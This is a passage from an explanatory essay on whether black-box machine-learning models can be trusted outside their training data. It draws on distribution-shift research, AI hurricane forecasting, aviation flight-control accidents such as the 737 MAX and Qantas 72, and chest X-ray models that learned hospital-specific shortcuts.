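Scanner tags make it seem that a held-out score says nothing about performance elsewhere. For many models and datasets, however, the two are closely related. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks. They plotted each model's held-out accuracy against its accuracy on data from a different source. In most of their comparisons, the points fell close to a line of the form

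Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. If a is −0.5 and b is 1, a model with 90% held-out accuracy would score about 78% on the new data, and one with 99% would score about 97%. Every model loses accuracy, but anyone who knows the line can calculate how much.

The line often fit closely. It accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models trained on ImageNet and tested on new photographs gathered in the same way, and for 98.4% on satellite images from later years. The fit was weaker for wildlife photographs from cameras in new places, at 88% for models first trained on ImageNet and 54% for models trained from scratch.

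These results are compatible with underspecification. Miller and colleagues compared models that ranged from poor to very good, and a line can describe that whole range even when models with the same held-out score differ from one another. In one of their own comparisons, which used images of lymph node tissue from several hospitals, models with about 95% held-out accuracy had accuracies ranging from 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a hospital absent from the training data. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this variation. Randomly altering the training images reduced it considerably but did not eliminate it.

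Models with better held-out scores can even do worse on new data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can cause this. A shortcut can have the same effect. Suppose another classifier ignores the scanner tag and diagnoses patients from the rest of the image with 90% accuracy at both hospitals. A developer who compared held-out scores would choose the classifier that reads the tag, which is 95% accurate on held-out data but only 50% accurate at the new hospital.

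Finding the line also requires correctly labelled data from the new setting, and a developer who has that data could simply test the model on it. The line is more useful for judging further models. Once the developer has tested a few models to establish it, they can estimate how another will do in that setting from its held-out score alone. Before anyone has collected data in a new setting, the results of Miller and colleagues give some reason for optimism but don't provide a reliable estimate of a model's score there.

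### Networks that fall back on a constant answer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs often drift towards a single answer. This is usually close to the answer that would minimise the average training error if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier with ten equally common classes, that answer is a probability of 10% for each. The pattern appeared in eight datasets of images and text, with several network designs and three ways of measuring training error.

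The researchers traced the effect to the later layers of the network. Each layer multiplies the signal from the previous one by a set of weights, then adds constants called biases. Training adjusts the weights to the patterns in familiar inputs. An unfamiliar input matches these patterns less well, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases largely determine the output. In the networks Kang and colleagues examined, the biases alone produced an output close to the best constant answer.

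Developers can use this tendency to make a network cautious. In one experiment, a network learned to predict the reward for each possible answer, with 1 point for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess scores 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points on average, so the best single response to use for every input is to abstain. As inputs became less like the training data, the network tended to move towards abstaining, although it had no separate mechanism for recognising such inputs.

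This finding and the theorem of Hein and colleagues can both hold because they concern different inputs. The theorem covers inputs that grow without limit, while Kang and colleagues used rotated digits, noisy photographs, sketches and similar material. The confidence figures for CIFAR-10 fit both accounts, because average confidence fell from 95% on familiar pictures to 80% on house numbers but stayed far above 10%. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including images deliberately altered to fool the network, and they cannot yet say exactly when the pattern holds.

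The drift would not help at the hospital with the misleading scanner tag either. Kang and colleagues assume that only the inputs change, while the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same. At the second hospital the images look just like the training images, so there is no reason to expect the network's confidence to fall.

### Predicting which questions a language model will get wrong

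People can also predict failures by studying the tasks rather than the network. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) did this for language models in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They rated test questions on 18 scales for demands such as reasoning and specialist knowledge, and collected results from 15 models on 63 tasks. From these ratings they could predict whether a given model would answer a given question correctly. Their predictions were better than predictions made directly from the question's text, especially for kinds of task that the predictor had not been trained on.

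The method does not require understanding the language model's parameters, so it counts against the claim that nobody can predict where a black box will fail. But its predictions are probabilities, and the scales may miss weaknesses their designers did not think to rate. In a safety-critical use, an engineer would also need to know how often the method mispredicts the most dangerous errors.

### A weather model that had never seen a strong hurricane

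Sun and colleagues chose which weather to leave out of their model's training data, whereas researchers in most studies of unfamiliar inputs have to estimate how far the inputs lie from the training data. They trained FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather, on a reconstruction of the weather from 1979 to 2015. For one group of models, they removed every moment when the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger tropical cyclones have lower central pressure, so this removed roughly all storms of Categories 3 to 5, the top three levels of the hurricane scale.

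The cut removed a quarter of the data. To check that any failure was not just due to having less data, the researchers trained a control group with a random quarter removed but all the strong storms left in. They trained five copies of each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

The control models forecast these storms fairly well but tended to make them too weak. The models trained without strong storms did well for about a day. Then, as the pressure approached 988 hPa, their storms almost stopped strengthening, and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in the training data, these models predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a day, they forecast a moderate Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5, and nothing in the forecast indicated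 that it was wrong.

The usual scores did not reveal the problem either. The models trained without strong storms were about as good as the others at forecasting global weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of the Category 5 storms. They failed only at forecasting the intensity of storms stronger than any in their training data.

But the model failed close to where its training data stopped. Someone who knew that the data included no tropical storm below 988 hectopascals could have guessed roughly where the forecasts would go wrong, without understanding the model's parameters. It would have been difficult to know which limit mattered. The training data did include pressures below 988 hectopascals in storms outside the tropics, but those storms form differently and did not help. A check on pressure alone would therefore have classed Hurricane Lee as similar to the training data.

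Checking the training data for each ocean separately could have wrongly suggested that the models would fail. When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms in only the North Atlantic or only the western Pacific from the training data, the models could still forecast many of the strong storms there, although less well than models trained on all the data, because they had learned from similar storms in other oceans. Their performance depended on whether the training data included storms of the same kind and strength from any ocean, and judging that takes a meteorologist.

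### Do newer weather models have the same limit?

Sun and colleagues tested one model, chosen partly because training it took little computing power, and expected other models to have the same weakness. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* seemed to confirm this in 2026. Three AI models underestimated how often weather records would be broken and by how much, and their errors grew with the size of the new record.

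Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, argue that this pattern does not prove a failure to extrapolate. Each of the three models gives a single forecast, which training pushes towards the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 38 or 42 degrees. The best single forecast is 40, which will be 2 degrees too low if the temperature reaches 42. Even a perfect forecast of the average would therefore fail a test that included only the days that reached 42.

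A fairer test uses models that forecast a range of outcomes with probabilities, and counts false alarms as well as missed records. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four such AI models with the leading physics-based system on land temperatures and winds in 2022. The AI models forecast record heat and cold better at almost every lead time from two to ten days. For heat, their advantage grew as the records became more extreme, partly because the physics-based system predicted too many extreme records. For wind, their advantage shrank with stronger records and longer forecasts. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) also found that AI models forecast record heat better in every region considered, and confirmed this with weather station measurements.

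These findings are compatible with the hurricane experiment. Van Velthoven and colleagues defined records separately for each place and month, so a temperature that broke a record in one country may have been ordinary in another. The models could have learned about similar heat from other places, just as FourCastNet learned about strong storms from other oceans. By contrast, Sun and colleagues had removed the strongest storms anywhere on the planet from the training data.

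### The 2026 hurricane season

In daily use, AI models have become the best available guides to where a hurricane will go. Michael Lowry (2026), a hurricane specialist, reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that up to 6 September DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors of any public model in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. Its five-day track forecasts were up to 30% more accurate than the official ones from the US National Hurricane Center, and its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones. The model's forecasts could still be erratic, and those for Hurricane Lowell at first shifted far more than the official ones.

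In October, Hurricane Isaias struck Destin, Florida, as a Category 2 storm. According to Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026), DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall three days ahead to within a few hours. The main physics-based systems put the landfall too far west and at least a day late, with track errors more than double the five-year average. Those systems calculate the weather from known equations, but they still failed badly on a fairly ordinary storm.

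A model's accuracy on a storm's path is a poor guide to its accuracy on the storm's strength. Sun and colleagues point out that common large-scale winds mostly determine the path, so a model can learn about paths from everyday weather. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that FGN, a DeepMind model, located about 90% of the 41 storms they scored from 2025 more accurately than the leading physics-based system, but still tended to underestimate peak winds. The European weather centre's AI model did well on paths in 2025, but Lowry reports that its intensity forecasts were worse than historical averages. The model consistently underestimated storms' strength, so its developers could correct for the error. In tests on 2025 storms, their correction cut the intensity error to a third.

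DeepMind's cyclone model avoids much of this problem because Alet and colleagues also trained it on the records of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones, including their wind speeds. The global weather data used to train most AI models is too coarse to show a cyclone's strongest winds. On storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's average five-day track error was 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for the leading physics-based system. Its intensity forecasts were also better than those of a specialised US hurricane model.

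Forecasters don't have to rely on the AI model alone. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the National Hurricane Center began using it in official forecasts in 2025, alongside physics-based models and the judgement of its staff. Redundancy helps when models' errors are not strongly correlated, and Alet and colleagues found that the AI model's errors were often less correlated with those of the physics-based models than the physics-based models' errors were with one another. Adding the AI model to a weighted average of the others improved track forecasts by 28% on average and intensity forecasts by 6%.

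The season's record is strong evidence about the kinds of storm that occur every year, since each one provides dozens of forecasts to check. It is much weaker evidence about a storm stronger than any in the training data. Even among known storms, the strongest are so rare that Sun and colleagues had only 20 to test, by their definition, from six years of global weather. If a model forecast all 20 correctly, and they were independent and representative, its failure rate on such storms could still be as high as about one in seven, at the usual 95% confidence level.

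## What do the aviation cases show?

Flight-control software moves an aircraft's control surfaces immediately, whereas a person checks an AI hurricane forecast before anyone acts on it. In several well-known cases, the software acted on false data. Investigators published detailed accounts of most of these cases, so we can tell which assumption failed in each and whether anyone had written it down.

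Three of the four cases below involve the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift.

| Case | Assumption | What broke it | What the software did | Written down beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Pilots would quickly recognise and counter an unwanted nose-down movement | A false sensor reading that also set off other alerts | Pushed the nose down repeatedly | Yes |
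| Air France 447, 2009 | Measured airspeed would stay reliable, or the pilots would cope without it | Ice crystals in the speed probes | Disconnected the autopilot, and later stopped the stall warning | The icing problem was known |
| Qantas 72, 2008 | No fault in a single sensor unit could cause a dive | Two false readings 1.2 seconds apart | Pitched the aircraft down | Apparently not |
| Airbus A320, 2025 | Corrupted data would not reach the controls | Probably a particle of radiation | Pitched the aircraft down briefly | Not publicly known |

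### Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. Boeing added a program called MCAS to push it back down. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed the program's approval in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). When the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the measured angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser, a horizontal surface at the tail, to lower the nose. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle was still too high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

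On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push until the last few, which they only partly reversed. The crash killed all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 59 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS again pushed the nose down, and the plane crashed, killing 157 people.

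The aircraft had two sensors, but MCAS needed a high reading from only one. Indonesian investigators listed this among nine contributing factors, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019). Shepardson (2019) reports that Boeing planned to revise the software to compare both sensors and keep MCAS off if they differed by 5.5 degrees or more. Under that rule, MCAS would have stayed off on both flights.

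When Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS operated when it should not, it assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it with the ordinary controls, act immediately to relieve the force on the control column and follow memorised procedures. Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they agreed with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. Boeing therefore classed the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". A hazard's class determines how strict the safety requirements are.

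Boeing also had pilots try out the failure in a simulator, but produced it by moving the stabiliser directly. On both accident flights, a false sensor reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. The simulator sessions included none of these warnings. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots. FAA guidance led Boeing to expect a response within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer, according to the Indonesian findings quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

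### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed in the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Its pitot probes, which measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air, had probably filled with ice crystals. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the French investigators, the BEA, as saying that the measured speeds disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to "alternate law", a mode with fewer automatic protections. The pilots then made inputs that destabilised the aircraft.

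The A330 has three sets of speed probes, but the same ice crystals could block more than one. When the computers could no longer determine which speed was right, they gave control to the pilots, as Airbus had designed them to. That design works only if the pilots can tell what has happened. The BEA found, in the NTSB's summary, that the failure messages did not help the crew to identify the blocked probes quickly or find the right procedure. The pilot flying kept pulling the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and stalled.

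AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. It later stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. The warning depended on the measured angle of attack, which the computers treated as invalid whenever the measured airspeed was below 60 knots. This rule is sensible on a runway, where there is too little airflow to position the sensor, but in the air it meant that a deep enough stall could silence the warning. If a pilot then lowered the nose, which is how to recover from a stall, the measured speed could rise above 60 knots and the warning would start again. The pilot could therefore take the warning as a sign that lowering the nose was wrong.

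Airbus and Air France already knew that the probes had a weakness. According to AVweb, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had confirmed how severe such a failure was but decided not to make replacement mandatory, and modifications began two days before the crash. The 60-knot limit was also an explicit rule. It relied on the further assumption that an aircraft with such a low measured speed did not need a stall warning. According to Flying's *The Final Chapter*, the BEA recommended a review of how the warning works at very low speeds.

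### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when its nose dropped. The nose-down command lasted less than two seconds, but the drop threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were hurt, 12 of them seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traced the dive to a few steps in the software that processed the angle of attack.

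The aircraft had three sensor units. For most measurements, the flight computers used the middle of the three values, which excludes a single false reading however wrong it is. This method had aerodynamic problems for angle of attack because of where the sensors were positioned, so the computers instead averaged units 1 and 2 and used all three to check for disagreement. If unit 1 or 2 differed too much from the others, the computers ignored new readings and used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. They then accepted the next readings as valid.

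This worked for almost every kind of fault. A single false spike started the 1.2-second wait and was usually over before the wait ended. A second spike had no effect unless it was present when the wait ended, in which case the computers accepted it. On the Qantas flight, the second spike was 50.6 degrees and the average was 26 degrees, so the other unit must have read only one or two degrees. The middle value would have been about the same as that correct reading, but the computers used the average and pushed the nose down.

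Airbus had added the wait to correct an earlier fault. The first version of the method came from the A320. During a test flight in December 1991, two units on one side of an A340 temporarily gave wrong values at the same time, and the computers rejected the third unit, which was right. Airbus redesigned the method for the A330 and A340 and chose 1.2 seconds as the longest time the aircraft could use an old value while manoeuvring. Its tests of the new version included the situation from the 1991 flight and others that engineers had thought of, but not two spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

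The safety assessment, which ran to more than 2,000 pages, identified the risk that a false high reading could cause a dive the crew could not counteract. It described one way this could happen, two units failing at once, and calculated its probability as less than one in a billion per flight hour. Airbus told investigators that it had assumed the method could withstand any failure of a single unit. The ATSB found no evidence that anyone had formally stated this assumption in the assessment or the specification. But the ATSB added that stating it would not necessarily have led to more analysis or testing, since Airbus had already considered the single-unit faults it knew of and believed the assumption to be true.

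An earlier incident had not revealed the problem either. In September 2006, the same sensor unit had produced the same kind of spikes, with false stall warnings for half an hour, but the aircraft's path was unaffected. The ATSB considered several possible causes of the unit's failure, including a strike by a high-energy particle, but lacked the evidence to decide between them.

The Qantas dive was the only one of its kind in 28 million flight hours, a rate of about 3.6 in 100 million. That was within the official limit for a "hazardous" failure, one in 10 million, but about 36 times Airbus's own target of one in a billion. However, a rate estimated from a single event is very uncertain. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 1.1 billion hours to one in 5 million, so 28 million hours of flying were not enough to show whether the design met the official limit.

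### The A320 software action of November 2025

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet in clear, smooth air when it pitched down and lost about 100 feet. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent database of the NTSB's records. In a preliminary assessment, Airbus identified the software design of the ELAC, a computer that controls the elevators and ailerons, as a possible contributing factor.

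On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. A high-energy particle can change a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Changing the last digit of a binary number alters its value by 1, but changing the digit ten places further left alters it by 1,024, so one particle can turn a sensible command into an extreme one.

*Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC, reports that no solar particle storm was under way on 30 October, so a cosmic ray from outside the solar system is a likelier cause than the Sun. The evidence for any particle strike is indirect, because Airbus inferred one by ruling out other explanations on a simulator. In July 2026, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) still described the computer's malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor", and the NTSB's investigation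 remained open in August.

The regulators acted before they were certain, ordering airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next passenger flight. According to SIDC, the recall covered about 6,000 aircraft worldwide, and fewer than 100 were still waiting for the fix by 1 December. In the United States, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covered 2,007 aircraft, and the agency estimated that about 550 of them might need the work.

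The hazard was not new, but EASA (2026) says that a software update introduced the vulnerability. The update, L104, was meant to protect against loss of control in flight, according to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*, and the remedy was to return to the previous version, L103+. As with the Qantas filter, a change meant to make the aircraft safer created a new way for it to fail.

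Regulators had already published guidance on particle strikes. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) lists many of the standard defences, such as a vote between several computers. Dewi Daniels helped to write the main standard for aircraft software and had worked on the A380's landing gear, whose software kept three copies of all critical data so that it could detect and repair a corrupted one. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that the other computers did not check and that the software did not protect well enough, but calls this a guess. Airbus has not published enough detail to show what the designers of L104 assumed, or whether they recorded their assumptions.

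### Did opacity cause these failures?

The software in these cases was conventional, with rules that engineers had written and other engineers could read. The cases show that unexamined assumptions are dangerous, but not that opacity caused the failures. None of them involved a black-box model, so they can't show whether a learned program would have done better or worse.

The ATSB reports wide agreement that when software contributes to an accident, the program has usually worked as designed and the flaw is in its requirements. Reading the code more carefully would not necessarily reveal such a flaw. Someone could understand every line of MCAS and still not know how a pilot would react to a shaking control column and several alerts at once. Boeing could test its assumption about that reaction only by putting pilots in a realistic simulation.

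The Qantas filter is different, because its flaw was visible in its own rules. The ATSB concluded that engineers could probably have found it by checking every type of input in each of the filter's modes, and especially at the change from one mode to another. A simplified version of that check has only a few cases:

| State of the filter | Correct reading from units 1 and 2 | False spike in unit 1 or 2 |
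|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Uses the reading | Ignores it and starts the 1.2-second wait |
| During the wait | Uses the remembered value | Uses the remembered value |
| End of the wait | Uses the reading | Uses the false reading |

The flaw is in the bottom right-hand cell. The ATSB accepts that such a check would be difficult for a whole flight-control system, but considers it easier to justify for a small change or a safety-critical function. Readability gave Airbus a chance to find the flaw before the accident, but did not guarantee that anyone would look for it.

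Understanding the method also helped Airbus afterwards to identify the exact pattern of spikes that could cause a dive, reproduce the elevator movements in a simulation and rewrite the method. Airbus then reviewed how the computers processed other measurements and found some less serious weaknesses. In the A320 case, airlines could fix the problem by reinstalling an earlier version of the software, without knowing why the new one had failed. They could do the same with a neural network, provided that the earlier version had a good record and the aircraft had not come to depend on the new one.

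Accident reports are also a biased sample, because they leave out the flights on which the same software prevented an accident. Airbus told the ATSB that modern aircraft with more complex systems, including the A320 and A330, have lower accident rates than earlier generations. Better engines, training and navigation may account for some of the difference. Even so, four failures do not show that flight-control software makes flying more dangerous overall.

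### Readable to its makers, opaque to its pilots

Defenders of the argument against black boxes can reply that a system may be opaque to some people and not to others. Boeing's engineers could read MCAS, but the flight manual did not mention it, according to Newser's *737 Max Sensor Faulted in Lion Air Crash*. AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019) reports the Indonesian finding that the pilots were never told how to respond quickly to its malfunctions. Boeing also rejected the idea of an indicator light for MCAS, according to a heading in the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. MCAS was a black box to the Lion Air crews because it was secret, much as COMPAS is to a defendant in court.

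The reply is right about the pilots' position, and Air France 447 is a milder example. The crew could have learned the aircraft's rules from its documentation, but the A330 did not show them the angle of attack. So they would have had to infer the stall from other instruments while also attending to several messages.

The evidence is mixed on how much difference it would have made if the pilots had known about MCAS. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, a different crew survived the same sensor fault on the same aircraft without any description of MCAS. They noticed that the aircraft kept trimming itself nose-down, and the captain cut power to the stabiliser motor with two switches. When he turned it back on, the problem returned, so he switched it off again and the crew flew on to their destination.

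The Ethiopian crew had more information because, after the Lion Air crash, the FAA had ordered that the flight manual describe the effects of a false sensor reading and tell pilots to use the same two switches and leave them off. The crew discussed the switches, and the flight data suggest that they used them. But the stabiliser was already holding the nose down, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column. The data suggest that the power was back on about half a minute before impact, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

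Both flights weaken the claim that secrecy alone caused the accidents. A crew that knows how a system works may still have too little time or strength to correct it. The NTSB recommended displays that show pilots which action is most urgent, and publishing the MCAS code would not have given them that guidance. The pilots needed a short account of what the system could do, a clear sign when it was acting and a reliable way to stop it. Engineers could in principle provide all three for a neural network, although it would be harder to describe in advance everything the network could do.

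### What a learned component would add

People chose each rule in the conventional programs, including the 1.2-second wait, the treatment of readings below 60 knots as invalid and the use of only one sensor for MCAS. Investigators could look for the reason behind a rule and, in the Qantas case, ask Airbus about a decision made 17 years before the accident. A learned component may depend on a condition that nobody chose, as the kidney model depended on the time of a blood test. Investigators would then have no designer to ask about the condition and no specification that should have included it.

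The ATSB's suggested check would also be much harder for a learned system. The Qantas filter has a handful of modes, which an engineer can list. A ReLU network also has a finite number of regions, but a large network has too many to check one by one. Researchers have exhaustively checked small collision-avoidance networks, whose inputs are a few numbers such as distance and speed, but a network that processes camera images has far more inputs.

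Aviation's written procedures also depend on engineers being able to trace a design back to its reasons. Under ARP4754, an industry guideline from 1996, developers should state their assumptions, pass them on to the people who need them and justify them with data. They should also be able to trace each requirement to a broader requirement or a specific design decision. Developers can trace a learned component's training data and required performance in this way, but usually not its individual parameters.

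A learned component could be used without making an aircraft less safe, though, for example to estimate the angle of attack from other instruments and flag a sensor that disagrees. The ATSB mentions comparing pitch with angle of attack as one of the checks that could have prevented the Qantas dive. The component could still fail, but designers could limit the effect by allowing it only to raise an alert or exclude a doubtful reading.

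### Machine learning in aircraft today

Civil aviation has so far used machine learning mainly on the ground and to give advice. Airlines use it to predict which parts will need maintenance. Since 2021, flight dispatchers at Alaska Airlines have used a program called Flyways, which suggests routes that they can accept or reject. A dispatcher and then a crew would have to accept a bad suggestion before it affected a flight. EASA has been drafting rules for machine-learning components in aircraft, and researchers are working on networks that locate a runway in a camera image.

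Airbus tested a more ambitious use in its ATTOL project, which ended in 2020. An A350 test aircraft taxied, took off and landed automatically using cameras and image recognition. About 450 of the project's roughly 500 flights collected video to develop the software. Six flights tested the automatic system, each with five take-offs and landings. Even if all 30 landings had gone perfectly, the rule of three would show only that the system failed on fewer than about one landing in ten.

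Military trials have given learned programs more control. In 2023, one flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. In 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab tested a program from the company Helsing in a Gripen E fighter. The X-62A and the Gripen each carried a safety pilot who could take over.

Airline pilots' associations want to keep that kind of human safeguard. In 2023, the US-based Air Line Pilots Association, the European Cockpit Association and their international federation formed a coalition against plans to let airliners fly with a single pilot at the controls. Their campaign is about crew size, whatever software would replace the second pilot, but it bears on black-box systems because a crew is often the last safeguard when software fails. That safeguard also depends on the pilots understanding what has gone wrong. Air France 447 had two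 copilots at the controls when its probes iced up, and the captain returned about a minute and a half later, but the crew never recovered from the stall.

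## What do the medical cases show?

Unlike the flight-control software, medical prediction models are usually trained on past patients' records. The best-known failures date from 2018 to 2021, and they differ in what the developers had assumed.

| Assumption about | Case | What went wrong | How people found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data source | Pneumonia and COVID-19 models for chest X-rays | Networks recognised where an image came from | Tests at other hospitals and experiments on the images |
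| The equipment | Skin cancer model | Ink and scale bars in the picture caused false alarms | Pictures with and without the marks |
| The meaning of the label | Epic's first sepsis model | Training labels reflected when doctors acted | A test with another definition of sepsis |
| The patient population | Epic's first sepsis model | Accuracy was lower where patients were sicker | A comparison of hospitals |
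| The clinical workflow | Retinal screening in Thailand | The system rejected over a fifth of the images | Observation of nurses at work |

### X-rays that identify the hospital

The misleading scanner tags described earlier were hypothetical, but Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found real ones. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. One of their neural networks, trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images, had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from those two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

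The first figure was misleading even for the two hospitals that supplied the training data. When Zech and colleagues scored the hospitals separately, the same network had an AUC of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. It scored higher on the combined images because pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images (1.2%), and it could improve its score by distinguishing between the hospitals.

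The size of this advantage is easy to calculate. About 91% of the X-rays labelled as pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from NIH. Suppose a rule ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. Given one random image with pneumonia and one without, it ranks them correctly if the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH, which has a probability of 0.91 × 0.80 = 0.73. With a probability of about 0.25, both images come from the same hospital and the rule has to guess. Its AUC is therefore

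0.73 + 0.25/2 ≈ 0.86.

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule on their test images. A network they trained to name the hospital was right for all but 14 of 30,450 images from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Most regions of a typical NIH image were also sufficient on their own to identify the source, so removing the tokens would not have hidden it.

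To check that differences in pneumonia rates caused the problem, the researchers assembled five training sets of equal size. Each had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the share of pneumonia cases from each of the two hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
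| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

A developer who chose the network with the highest held-out score would pick the one in the last row, which did worst in Indiana. The balanced network had the lowest held-out score but did best there.

The Indiana figures are imprecise, since only 39 of the X-rays there had a pneumonia label. Two other networks, each trained at a single hospital, scored slightly lower in Indiana than at the hospital where they were trained, but neither difference was statistically significant. With so few cases, a moderate decline could have gone undetected. The network trained on both hospitals had the largest fall, yet its 0.815 was the highest of the three scores in Indiana. Much of the fall occurred because its initial score was inflated. A hospital in Indiana might have been right to choose that network, but it would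 have greatly overestimated how well it would perform.

Reading the network's almost seven million parameters would not have revealed any of this. A network could tell X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department without a single error, and the researchers found out why only when they went through the images by hand. The two units used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a model could use these differences to predict it even if the model was used only at Mount Sinai.

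### COVID-19 models and mismatched collections

Zech and colleagues built their networks for a simulated screening task. Two years later, during the pandemic, hospitals wanted models they could use immediately. Many developers took their positive and negative X-rays from separate collections, so any consistent difference between the collections perfectly predicted the diagnosis.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way as several published models. They took 408 COVID-positive X-rays from a public collection drawn from scientific papers and websites, and the negative X-rays from NIH. They also built a second dataset that seemed safer, because its positive and negative images both came from the Valencia region of Spain and the same research team had published them.

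The networks had an AUC of about 0.99 on held-out images from the dataset they were trained on, but only 0.70 and 0.76 when DeGrave and colleagues tested them on the other dataset. Since an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over chance. This happened even with the more carefully assembled dataset, in which the negative images came from one hospital, the positive images came from several, and the two groups dated from different periods.

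The researchers considered other explanations for the gap between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals. Simpler models had the same gap, so the size of the network did not cause it. The gap also remained when the researchers made the two datasets' labels more alike by counting a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

To find out what the networks used instead, DeGrave and colleagues applied a post-hoc explanation that highlights the most influential parts of an image. It sometimes highlighted the lungs, but it often highlighted the markers for left and right, which differed in style between the collections. When the researchers swapped these markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative one rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Only 4 of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the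 same size had a larger effect. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of another negative image raised the estimate from about one in 76,000 to just under 1%. Patients' positions differed between the collections, so the height of the shoulders helped to identify which collection an image came from.

Testing a network at a new hospital reveals only the shortcuts that fail there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or back, in images from either dataset. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both datasets, a network that recognised sex would do better than chance on both without detecting the disease. The researchers concluded that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance, even though the external AUCs were well above 0.5.

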